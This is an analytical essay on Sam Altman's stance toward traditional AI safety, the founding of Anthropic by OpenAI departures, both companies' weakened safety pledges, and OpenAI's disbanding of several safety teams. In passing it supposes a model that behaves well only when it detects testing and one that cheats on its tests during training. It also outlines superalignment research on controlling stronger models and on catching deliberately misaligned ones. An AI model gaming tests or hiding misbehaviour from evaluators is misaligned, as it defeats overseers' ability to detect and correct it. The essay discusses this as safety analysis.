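In the same answer he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us," and that it was impossible to overstate the importance of alignment work. In the short term he worried more about "accidental misuse" than about an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil. Later in the interview he said AGI safety deserved to be its own category because irreversible situations were so easy to imagine. Strangely, Altman mocked the traditional thinkers and then agreed with them about the stakes and about why ordinary safety engineering might not be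 enough.

He also misdescribed them. Bostrom's machine never decides to be evil, and Altman knew this, because he explained in 2015 that an indifferent AI was the more likely danger. He used a similar caricature with Cowen in 2025, saying that one camp of AI thinkers feared a misaligned AI that "wakes up, whatever, intentionally takes over the world." He then said he was more scared of a neglected possibility, which was that if everyone talks to the same model and it keeps learning from them, it might subtly change what the whole world believes without anyone, including the model, intending it. This is a real worry, and it's much closer to the traditional one than he suggested, since both involve people losing control to a system that doesn't intend to harm them.

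Altman's more substantial change in the Loizos interview was about research. In 2015 he had thought that work on capabilities and work on alignment were almost entirely separate, which would mean a company could race ahead on capabilities while safety fell behind. He now said that they were "almost the same thing," and that progress in one had helped the other. On that view, building better models, as OpenAI had come to do, is itself a contribution to safety.

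Altman's language was starkest in May 2023, when he signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Independent said his warnings that month echoed Bostrom.

By 2025 Altman was writing more about what people would gain from AI. In a February blog post, he said that some limits for AGI safety would probably be unpopular, but that OpenAI should generally lean towards giving individuals more power as AGI approached. He feared that authoritarian governments would otherwise use AI to control their populations. In "The Gentle Singularity," published that June, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and predicted that the 2030s would bring enormous abundance and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes.

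The New Yorker article, in an extract that thezvi reproduces, also makes Marantz's complaint that Altman had reduced the alignment problem to an annoyance, and applies it to this essay. The complaint is only half fair. Altman did use social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, and he didn't mention extinction. But he also said that the best path might be to solve alignment first and only then focus on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. By solving it he meant being able to "robustly guarantee" that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. Hardly anyone in the traditional school would object to such a demanding standard, but they would object to how relaxed the essay sounds about meeting it.

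Altman didn't want to slow down in July 2025. When the comedian Theo Von asked him about it, he replied that AI companies were in a race and that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, somebody else would (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). A year later, just after the Hugging Face attack, he said on a podcast that the singularity had arrived and would be "hugely positive."

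His position on speed then changed within weeks. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* listed him among the leaders who supported pacing the advance of AI's capabilities. On 11 September 2026, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* relayed a Bloomberg report that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. The next day Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Gupta's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (2026), Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted pacing would have drawbacks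 but said it was worth them.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, promised to give outside evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would restrain themselves, especially if they weren't sure their competitors would do the same.

Altman agreed to this without accepting the traditional conclusion that nobody should build the most dangerous systems until they know how to control them, however long that takes. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast. A company can pace its releases and keep learning from each one, which is iterative deployment with longer gaps.

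### Temperament, facts or priorities

Altman and traditional safety researchers make different decisions about AI, in addition to any difference in temperament. He has spent years releasing increasingly capable systems while saying that nobody has solved alignment, which a traditional safety researcher would not do. The "vibes" remark suggests a difference in temperament, and there is some evidence for one. Altman is habitually optimistic, and his complaint in 2023 was about what the traditional thinkers reveal about themselves, which is a comment on their psychology, not their argument.

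Most of the disagreement seems to be about facts. Altman expects progress to be gradual enough for people to learn from it, thinks better models help make AI safer, and prefers many powerful AIs to one. Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt all of this. Researchers could test some of it by taking safety methods that work on one model and applying them unchanged to a much stronger model in a closed environment. If the methods kept working, or failed first in small and obvious ways, that would support Altman. If they failed suddenly, or if the stronger model behaved well only when it could tell it was being tested, that would support the traditional school. Experiments on systems that people still control can't fully settle what would happen if they lost control.

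People who agree about the facts could still have different priorities. Suppose two executives both think that releasing a system today carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and that a year's delay would cut this to 4%. One waits, while the other releases it because she thinks a less careful rival will release one first, or because she puts more weight on the diseases AI might cure in the meantime. Altman gave Von a similar reason for not waiting. To judge how much of the disagreement comes from priorities, it would help to know how much risk he thinks a given delay would remove, and how long he would wait if nobody else did.

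The one partial test came in August 2026, a month before Altman endorsed Amodei's call. According to Berkowitz, OpenAI said then that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. This shows that Altman will accept some delay without an agreement among the laboratories. But he and the traditional school both recognise cybersecurity as a danger in present systems, so the decision is weak evidence of what he would do about a danger that only the school's theory predicts.

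His commercial interests make all of this harder to judge. Between 2015 and 2023, Altman's factual beliefs moved towards the ones most convenient for an AI company. The MIRI response similarly complains that OpenAI as a whole must have changed its mind about something to justify decisions that its earlier views would have ruled out. Convenient beliefs can be true, and by 2023 Altman had seen eight more years of research. His support for a slowdown in 2026 is more persuasive than his earlier optimism because it could cost OpenAI money, though it would cost less if every rival slowed down too.

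## Why OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. The Decoder used their exit as its example when it presented Altman's "vibes" remark as an explanation for the departures. Their exit is a good test of that explanation because Amodei has discussed his reasons for leaving many times, and Farrow and Marantz obtained private notes he kept while working for Altman.

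### Who left and what they planned

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. It credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that came before ChatGPT, and with setting its research direction with Sutskever. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman wished them well and looked forward to years of collaboration. Amodei told the staff that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

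Nobody mentioned a disagreement, and Altman said that the company's focus on safety research had "never been stronger." The silence is weak evidence of agreement, since the people leaving were negotiating their exit through lawyers and had good reason to be polite. OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that year, and the announcement gave Mira Murati responsibility for research, product and partnerships together. So the people who wanted to do less product work left just as OpenAI was tying its research more closely to its products.

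Only some of the founders had been safety researchers at OpenAI, though The Decoder calls them "former OpenAI safety researchers." Chris Olah studied what happens inside neural networks, which almost anyone would call safety research. But Jack Clark had run policy, and Tom Brown had been one of the main engineers of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, had managed engineers and recruited staff before working on safety and policy. Dario had written about AI accidents since 2016, but his main achievement at OpenAI was making language models bigger and more capable. Paul Christiano, who had led much of the company's alignment research, left in January 2021 and did not join them.

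They set Anthropic up as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Amodei had described what he wanted in a long memo during his last weeks at OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal feature that To Vima republished. He wrote that "market companies" such as OpenAI expected to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI, while a "public-good company" would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI more directly. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

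Amodei wanted to work on the most powerful models. His strategy was a "race to the top," in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). He believes this works only if the company is itself at the frontier.

### The promise to stop competing

Amodei's best-documented dispute with Altman over safety policy was about Microsoft's 2019 investment and its effect on OpenAI's charter, which Amodei had helped to write. The charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead. The New Yorker calls this the "merge-and-assist" clause.

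The promise could prevent a race. Suppose OpenAI and another lab are both about two years from AGI, with the other lab slightly ahead, and each would like to spend the last six months on safety tests. If each fears that the other will skip the tests to finish first, both may skip them. But if the leading lab knows that OpenAI will stop competing and lend it researchers and compute, it can spend six months on the tests without worrying that OpenAI will overtake it.

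According to the extracts that thezvi reproduces, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands before the Microsoft deal, with preserving this clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision in it that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman told the magazine that he doesn't remember this.

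A veto would make the promise much less reassuring. Microsoft had invested in the hope of a return, so it would have had little reason to let a competitor absorb OpenAI. In the example, the leading laboratory would have to guess both whether OpenAI would keep its word and what Microsoft would do, and it might decide to skip the tests after all.

Still, "eighty per cent" is an exaggeration. OpenAI had promised to assist a rival, not necessarily to merge with it, and Microsoft's power to block mergers would not have prevented OpenAI from halting its own work or sending researchers to help. OpenAI had also left itself to judge which rivals were safety-conscious enough, so the promise was easy to escape even before Microsoft invested. But Amodei could reasonably have minded that Altman had accepted his most important demand and then let the company sign an agreement that undercut it.

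Altman's reply doesn't dispute the veto. He says he doesn't remember the confrontation, and the public evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account. A chief executive might also have forgotten, or never noticed, one provision in a long contract. If Altman knew about it and denied it anyway, that would be much worse than agreeing to the veto, because investors often demand such terms and executives often give in.

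Amodei's brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board, had a separate objection. He thought the conversion to a capped-profit company seriously undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time that The New Yorker cites, he voted against it, but the company recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, and it produced minutes that record an abstention.

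Amodei stayed at OpenAI for a year and a half after the Microsoft deal. He asked for a promotion in 2019, and by November Altman had made him vice president of research. The veto may have damaged his trust in Altman, but it wasn't enough to make him leave.

### Rivalry over power and credit

The feature in To Vima, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, gives a less flattering account of the split. Safety was one reason, but the Amodeis and OpenAI's other leaders had also been fighting for years over who was in charge and who got the credit.

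Much of this concerned Greg Brockman. In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, had Brockman and Sutskever list every employee's contributions, and Amodei thought the firings that followed were needlessly cruel. When Musk left in 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman accepted, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told the two men they could remove him as chief executive if they thought he was doing badly. Brockman has confirmed an informal pact of this kind and called Altman's offer "purely altruistic." Altman disputes that he made it in exchange for the job.

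When Brockman later wanted to work on the GPT language models, Amodei refused to let him. Daniela, who co-led the project, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join, and Altman reluctantly kept him off it. Amodei also felt that Altman played down his contributions. He was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman hadn't told him they were going to meet Barack Obama.

Another quarrel followed within months of the promotion. The New Yorker, relying on Amodei's notes, reports that Altman summoned the siblings and said he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. The Wall Street Journal reports that he accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Both report that Daniela fetched the executive, who denied knowing about it, and that Altman then denied having made the claim. Altman told The New Yorker that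 this wasn't quite how he remembered it and that he had accused them only of "political behavior." Although it doesn't explain the alleged denial, the Journal's version of the accusation is closer to his description, since organising complaints to the board is political but falls well short of a coup.

Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and that he couldn't work with Brockman.

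Sutskever thought Amodei was asking for too much. His 2023 memo to the board criticised Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he didn't know Amodei's exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright. His account is useful evidence because he also distrusted Altman and had no obvious wish to make him look good.

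After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Anthropic briefly discussed a merger with OpenAI that might have put Amodei in charge of the combined company in Altman's place. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever testified that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement." Amodei had wanted OpenAI to remain free to merge with a competing laboratory.

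### Did they leave over "exactly these concerns"?

Amodei attributes his departure mostly to a lack of trust in OpenAI's leadership. In an interview that The Decoder summarised, he said he left because he had concluded that the leadership wasn't sincere and that people at the top made the decisions that mattered, about governance, safety studies and how to release models. He said technical disagreements were not the reason. He also said that anyone who works for a dishonest leader who doesn't truly want to improve the world is contributing to "something bad."

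According to Business Today (2026), he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang in June 2026 that it was pointless to argue with people he didn't trust and who didn't have "the same vision." He said the solution was for each side to go off and do its own thing.

"Vision" gives the vibes explanation some support, and OpenAI's leaders did disagree with Amodei about what the company was for. In 2017 an adviser Amodei had hired proposed that OpenAI could help laboratories and governments coordinate on advanced AI. Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and suggested selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered quitting. The Journal reports that the idea circulated only briefly, while the New Yorker reports that executives grew more excited about it and dropped it after several employees talked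 of leaving. Brockman maintains that he wasn't serious.

But this dispute was about geopolitics and money, while Altman's remark was about traditional AI safety. Amodei was much closer to Altman than to Yudkowsky on the central issue that divides Altman from that school, which is whether to solve the control problem before building very capable systems. He had led the work on GPT-3, and he left to build more models of the same kind. NDTV lists his belief in the benefits of scaling models up as part of the vision he left to pursue. So even if Altman's vibes had driven away everyone who wanted to wait for a solution, that would not explain why Amodei left.

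It's harder to separate distrust from ambition, since a person who wants power has a motive to call the man above him dishonest. Before the Microsoft deal, Amodei asked Altman for policies. At the end of 2020, he asked for a position in which he wouldn't have to rely on Altman. He might have decided that Altman's promises were worthless, or he might have wanted to run OpenAI all along, and both could be true.

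The fact that colleagues left with Amodei is some evidence that ambition was not the only motive. Most of them weren't competing with Brockman for control of research, and they gave up jobs at a leading laboratory for a company that did not exist yet. Some may have left out of personal loyalty, since Amodei had a recognised clique at OpenAI, called "the pandas" because he was fond of the animal. They may also have had reasons he has never described, since most of the detailed testimony is about the Amodei siblings.

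Amodei treats distrust of a leader as a safety concern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. On this view, if two laboratories used the same methods, the one with an untrustworthy chief executive would be more dangerous, because someone has to decide whether to hold back a model that looks wrong. In his notes, Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

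The Decoder is right that worries about safety helped to create Anthropic, but wrong to say they were "exactly these concerns". The founders' best-documented worry was that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. If anything, his honesty about not liking traditional AI safety would have reduced that problem.

### Later moves to Anthropic

Jan Leike joined OpenAI around the time Amodei's group left, and he took over OpenAI's alignment team. In May 2024 he resigned, complaining that OpenAI was neglecting safety, and later that month he joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research. Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that Leike had quit within hours of Sutskever, who went on to found the company Safe Superintelligence.

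John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic in August 2024. He told colleagues that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. About six months later he left Anthropic too, for Thinking Machines, the company Murati started after leaving OpenAI. He said that he enjoyed Anthropic's research environment but had found another opportunity extremely compelling.

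These moves are evidence against the view that the departing researchers simply belonged to the traditional school. Anthropic trains models as powerful as OpenAI's and sells them, so it would be a strange destination for people who thought that nobody should build such systems yet. Leike's choice makes more sense if he objected to how OpenAI was doing the work. Schulman's choice suggests that even an alignment researcher who goes straight from OpenAI to Anthropic, its main critic, may not be doing so in protest.

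### Anthropic under commercial pressure

Anthropic's founders objected to Altman. If his outlook weakened OpenAI's safety commitments, Anthropic should have kept its own commitments better than OpenAI did, but its record is mixed.

Anthropic's main commitment was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set rules for when the company should strengthen its safeguards or slow down. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not show that the risks of a more powerful model were under control. This promise applied even if every other laboratory carried on. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The Next Web wrote that the company had weakened its pledge to keep pace with competitors. In the same month, Amodei admitted in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed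 to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

A reasonable argument for dropping the promise is that if the most careful laboratory stops alone, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may end up with more dangerous AI. This follows from the race to the top, which requires Anthropic to stay at the frontier. But Altman made almost the same argument to Theo Von in 2025, when he said that if OpenAI didn't move quickly, somebody else would.

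Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the change in a list of nine complaints published in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which also covers $500 billion in compute deals, heavy internal spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden many state AI laws.

Amodei answered by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February but held back general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. He thought the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. He also cited strict biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law, and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He defended the new scaling policy as necessary for flexibility and called the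 compute deals ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some matters better, including the draft bill.

The Mythos delay is the best item on Amodei's list because Anthropic lost time against its rivals, which is hard to do for show. Still, the delay lasted months and ended in a release, and The Next Web notes that Anthropic released a version of its most powerful model four days before filing to go public. Mowshowitz doesn't think Amodei's decisions were schemes, but he suspects that other considerations forced the company's decisions in several cases.

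Some critics consider all of this far too little. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says Amodei told an interviewer that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic, which Coxon disavowed almost immediately. Coxon's resignation shows that safety researchers leave Anthropic too, though one case can't show whether they leave as often as they do at OpenAI.

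On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, while Anthropic raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

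The list of signers is weaker evidence than it looks. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that it includes accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, as well as safety researchers such as Soares. An accelerationist and Soares can't both be endorsing the same standard of safety, and some signers run their own AI companies. But the charge about the scaling policy doesn't depend on who signed, because Amodei accepts that the policy changed and disputes only whether the change was wrong.

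Anthropic's experience suggests that commercial pressure can weaken a safety commitment even when the chief executive takes traditional worries about AI very seriously. Altman's vibes therefore aren't needed to explain why OpenAI's commitments weakened, although his outlook may have made them weaken sooner or further. Two companies are a small sample, and they aren't independent, since the same people helped to shape both and both chose to compete at the frontier.

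OpenAI's merge-and-assist clause and Anthropic's pause commitment were similar promises to give up a position in a race. Each company made its promise when keeping it would have meant losing fairly little, and loosened it once billions of dollars were at stake. Amodei described OpenAI's change as a betrayal and Anthropic's as flexibility. He could fairly answer that Anthropic changed a published policy, whereas Altman, by Amodei's account, denied that the Microsoft provision existed. Commercial pressure explains why OpenAI would accept a veto from its largest investor, but not why Altman would tell his own head of research that the veto didn't exist.

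## What disbanding a safety team changed

OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, its AGI readiness team that October and its mission alignment team in early 2026. These closures don't necessarily show the same thing, though critics tend to list them as if they did. A company can disband a team without changing anyone's daily work, and it can keep a team on its organisation chart for months after the team has lost the means to do its job.

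It's more informative to ask separately whether the team's name survives, whether its people stay, whether its work continues, and whether anyone keeps the authority and compute to do that work.

The answers to these questions can differ. Suppose a hospital closes its infection-control office and moves the nurses on to the wards. Every nurse stays, and the wards may well get cleaner. But if the office could order a ward to shut and nobody can now, the hospital has lost a power that doesn't show up in a headcount. The fourth question therefore usually matters most. The name matters least, although a named team gives outsiders somebody to hold responsible.

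### Superalignment and the promise of compute

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave Sutskever and Leike's team four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI's standard for success included convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that it had solved the problem.

The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its efforts. The team would train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging. They would then search the trained system for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the network. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. All of this takes a lot of compute, and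 a team without it could hardly try the plan.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." This meant a fifth of what the company had secured by then, however many chips it bought later. "Secured" may include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. People often shorten the promise to 20% of OpenAI's compute, which would be much more.

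The phrase also doesn't specify how OpenAI would spread the compute over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team's work who said nobody ever told the team how it would be spread. The phrase could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

To see how much this matters, suppose that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. (The number is invented.) The team would then have had this many chips to use in each year:

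| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Mostly in the last year | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 15,000 |

The first reading gives the team four times as much computing in total as either of the others. Even under that reading, the team's share would be modest by the fourth year if the company grew quickly. If OpenAI had 800,000 chips by then, the team's 20,000 would be 2.5% of them.

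About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller allocation from the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but leadership routinely rejected this team's requests.

In a later New Yorker article, which thezvi excerpts, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said that it had only 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips."

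These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 20%, because the estimate seems to be a share of everything OpenAI had at the time, while the promise was a share of what it had in July 2023. In the example, if OpenAI had doubled its chips to 200,000 by the time the team closed, 1% to 2% would be 2,000 to 4,000 chips, fewer than the 5,000 on the second reading and far fewer than the 20,000 on the first. OpenAI would have been on schedule only if it had meant to deliver most of the compute in the final year.

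Few people probably understood the promise that way in 2023. Leike didn't talk as if he did. In a tweet quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount."

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment in 2024. The New Yorker reported that the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for activities that made money, and added in the next sentence, "OpenAI disputes this." It is unclear whether OpenAI was disputing only that belief or the low estimate as well.

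OpenAI had a better defence. In its announcement, it dedicated the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team its "chief basic research bet," and said it expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted compute that other teams used, and pointed out that the four years don't end until July 2027.

But when Leike complained, Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had been keeping its promise through other teams, she would presumably have said so.

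The promise had already helped OpenAI by then. In the spring of 2023, Altman had talked about endowing a prize for alignment research before switching to the idea of a team inside the company. Leike told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool." A researcher thinking of leaving over safety had a good reason to stay if a fifth of the company's secured compute was about to go to alignment.

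#### What was left after May 2024

The team lost much of its authority six months before OpenAI disbanded it. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and, according to Kahn, never returned to work at OpenAI, although he didn't formally leave until May. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of them said the team's shortage of compute got worse after the board crisis, while another said it had been a problem from the start. They disagree about the cause, but by either account the team was short of compute well before OpenAI closed it.

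In December 2023 the team still published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people trying to control something smarter than themselves. A source told Kahn that the lack of compute had held back the more ambitious ideas.

After Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that, according to OpenAI, its research teams would absorb the work and had begun doing so "weeks ago." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization* reported that Schulman would become scientific lead for alignment. He left for Anthropic in August, within three months of the change.

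Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, estimated for Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one critic's estimate, and it covers more than the superalignment team. Fortune also named researchers who had left, including Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, so reassignment did not keep everyone at the company.

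OpenAI had also moved most of its older alignment team into superalignment, as Leike said when the new team began. Closing the superalignment team therefore broke up the company's main group of alignment researchers, most of whom had worked on alignment since before that team existed.

roon says that OpenAI's present alignment team does "no more or less than" superalignment did, and that anyone who doubts the value of today's projects would have doubted the original ones. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, was more guarded when he testified in Musk's lawsuit. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that he said other teams were doing "some" of the research from superalignment and AGI readiness. Both men have ties to OpenAI, but Kolter's weaker claim is easier to believe because research rarely survives intact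 when its leaders and many of its staff leave.

Kolter also said about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, far more than the superalignment team ever had, but his total includes people who build product safeguards and those who write the rules for how models should behave.

The effect on compute is less clear. If roon is right that the alignment programme is now among the most compute-rich at OpenAI, its researchers may have more chips than superalignment ever got. But OpenAI had publicly promised superalignment a fixed quantity, so the team's leaders could at least complain when the company didn't deliver. Executives can cut the compute of a programme that depends on their goodwill without breaking any promise.

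### AGI readiness

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI and that the company was disbanding his AGI readiness team. Meyer (2024) writes in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team worked on policies to help both OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. According to Quartz, it advised the company on how ready the world was for AGI. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, looked for ways to control a very capable system.

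OpenAI moved the team's economists to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage wrote that the company was distributing the other staff "among other teams" but didn't say which. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that she couldn't see anywhere at OpenAI to continue that kind of work.

Some of the team's work continued. OpenAI moved the economic research elsewhere, and Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that some other projects were to go to the mission alignment team, which was then a month old. OpenAI disbanded that team too, less than a year and a half later. After each reorganisation, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had reassigned the work, but after two moves it is quite hard to tell whether anybody is still doing it.

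The AGI readiness team never had much formal power. It advised people, so its influence depended mostly on whether they listened, and that influence had been shrinking. Meyer reports that Brundage's job once included methods for testing AI safety and questions of national and international governance, but had narrowed to preparing for superhuman AGI. Over the same years, OpenAI hired people with political and diplomatic experience to run other parts of its policy work. Fast-growing companies often narrow early employees' roles in this way, and it need not reflect hostility to safety. But people whose job is to deal with governments on OpenAI's behalf have less reason than the readiness team did to tell the company that it isn't ready for AGI.

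As he left, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about the leaders, it was a strange time to close the team responsible for AGI readiness, unless they thought other teams would do the job better.

Brundage left partly to publish with fewer constraints. OpenAI offered to support his independent work with funding, compute credits and early access to models, but he hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to. His departure moved some of the team's work outside the company, where he could be blunter but OpenAI had less reason to listen to him.

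### Mission alignment

The mission alignment team causes the most confusion because of its name. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls it superalignment's "successor," and Gizmodo says it seems to have been, which would mean that OpenAI closed the same safety team twice.

The mission alignment team probably wasn't a successor to superalignment in any useful sense. Altman announced it on 25 September 2024, four months after superalignment ended, with Joshua Achiam in charge. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Data Phoenix says the team explained to employees and the public what the mission was and what effects AI has, and checked that the company's operations were consistent with the mission. None of this is research into controlling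 a system smarter than people. Superalignment's research had gone to OpenAI's research teams, and the projects mission alignment inherited came from AGI readiness.

Platformer first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its mission alignment team in the preceding weeks and transferred the team's seven employees. Panda (2026) reported the same change on 12 February in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*. As chief futurist, Achiam planned to study how the world would change in response to AI. When he resigned in July, about five months into the role, OpenAI lost the one person whose new job had some visible connection to the old team.

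The seven people who explained the mission to employees did useful work, but ending it did not make any model more dangerous. The checking role is more important. Suppose OpenAI wanted to sign a contract that would bring in a lot of money but make it harder to delay a risky model. A team responsible for the mission could object, and if executives had to answer in writing, the objection might change the contract. If the team could only send a memo, closing it would make little difference. Data Phoenix describes the checking but gives no sign that anyone had to answer the team's objections.

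So the mission alignment team's closure is poor evidence that OpenAI abandoned existential safety research, and better evidence that the company reorganises often. The team lasted less than a year and a half, and the superalignment team was even shorter-lived.

### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke told staff he was leaving his post as head of safety systems. Wired first reported it, and Fortune (2026) later listed his exit among that summer's high-profile departures. Heidecke had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. According to TNW, his work included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. This put him much closer to release decisions than Brundage or Achiam had been.

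Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who had been head of alignment and whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI before, became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent one.

This reorganisation mainly changed who at OpenAI had the authority to refuse whom. OpenAI disbanded nothing. The safety systems organisation kept its name and continued its work under Jain, but it lost senior people. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams, also left that month.

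Chen argued that safety work should be part of developing the most advanced models, with an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about them. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes the same statement. Chen has a good point about timing. If a model starts cheating on its tests in the second week of training, a safety researcher who works with the training team might notice at once and help change the reward, delaying the work by a few days. A separate safety team that first examines the finished model might find the same fault five months later, after the company has told customers to expect the model. By then the fault is harder to remove, and the company is less willing to hear about it.

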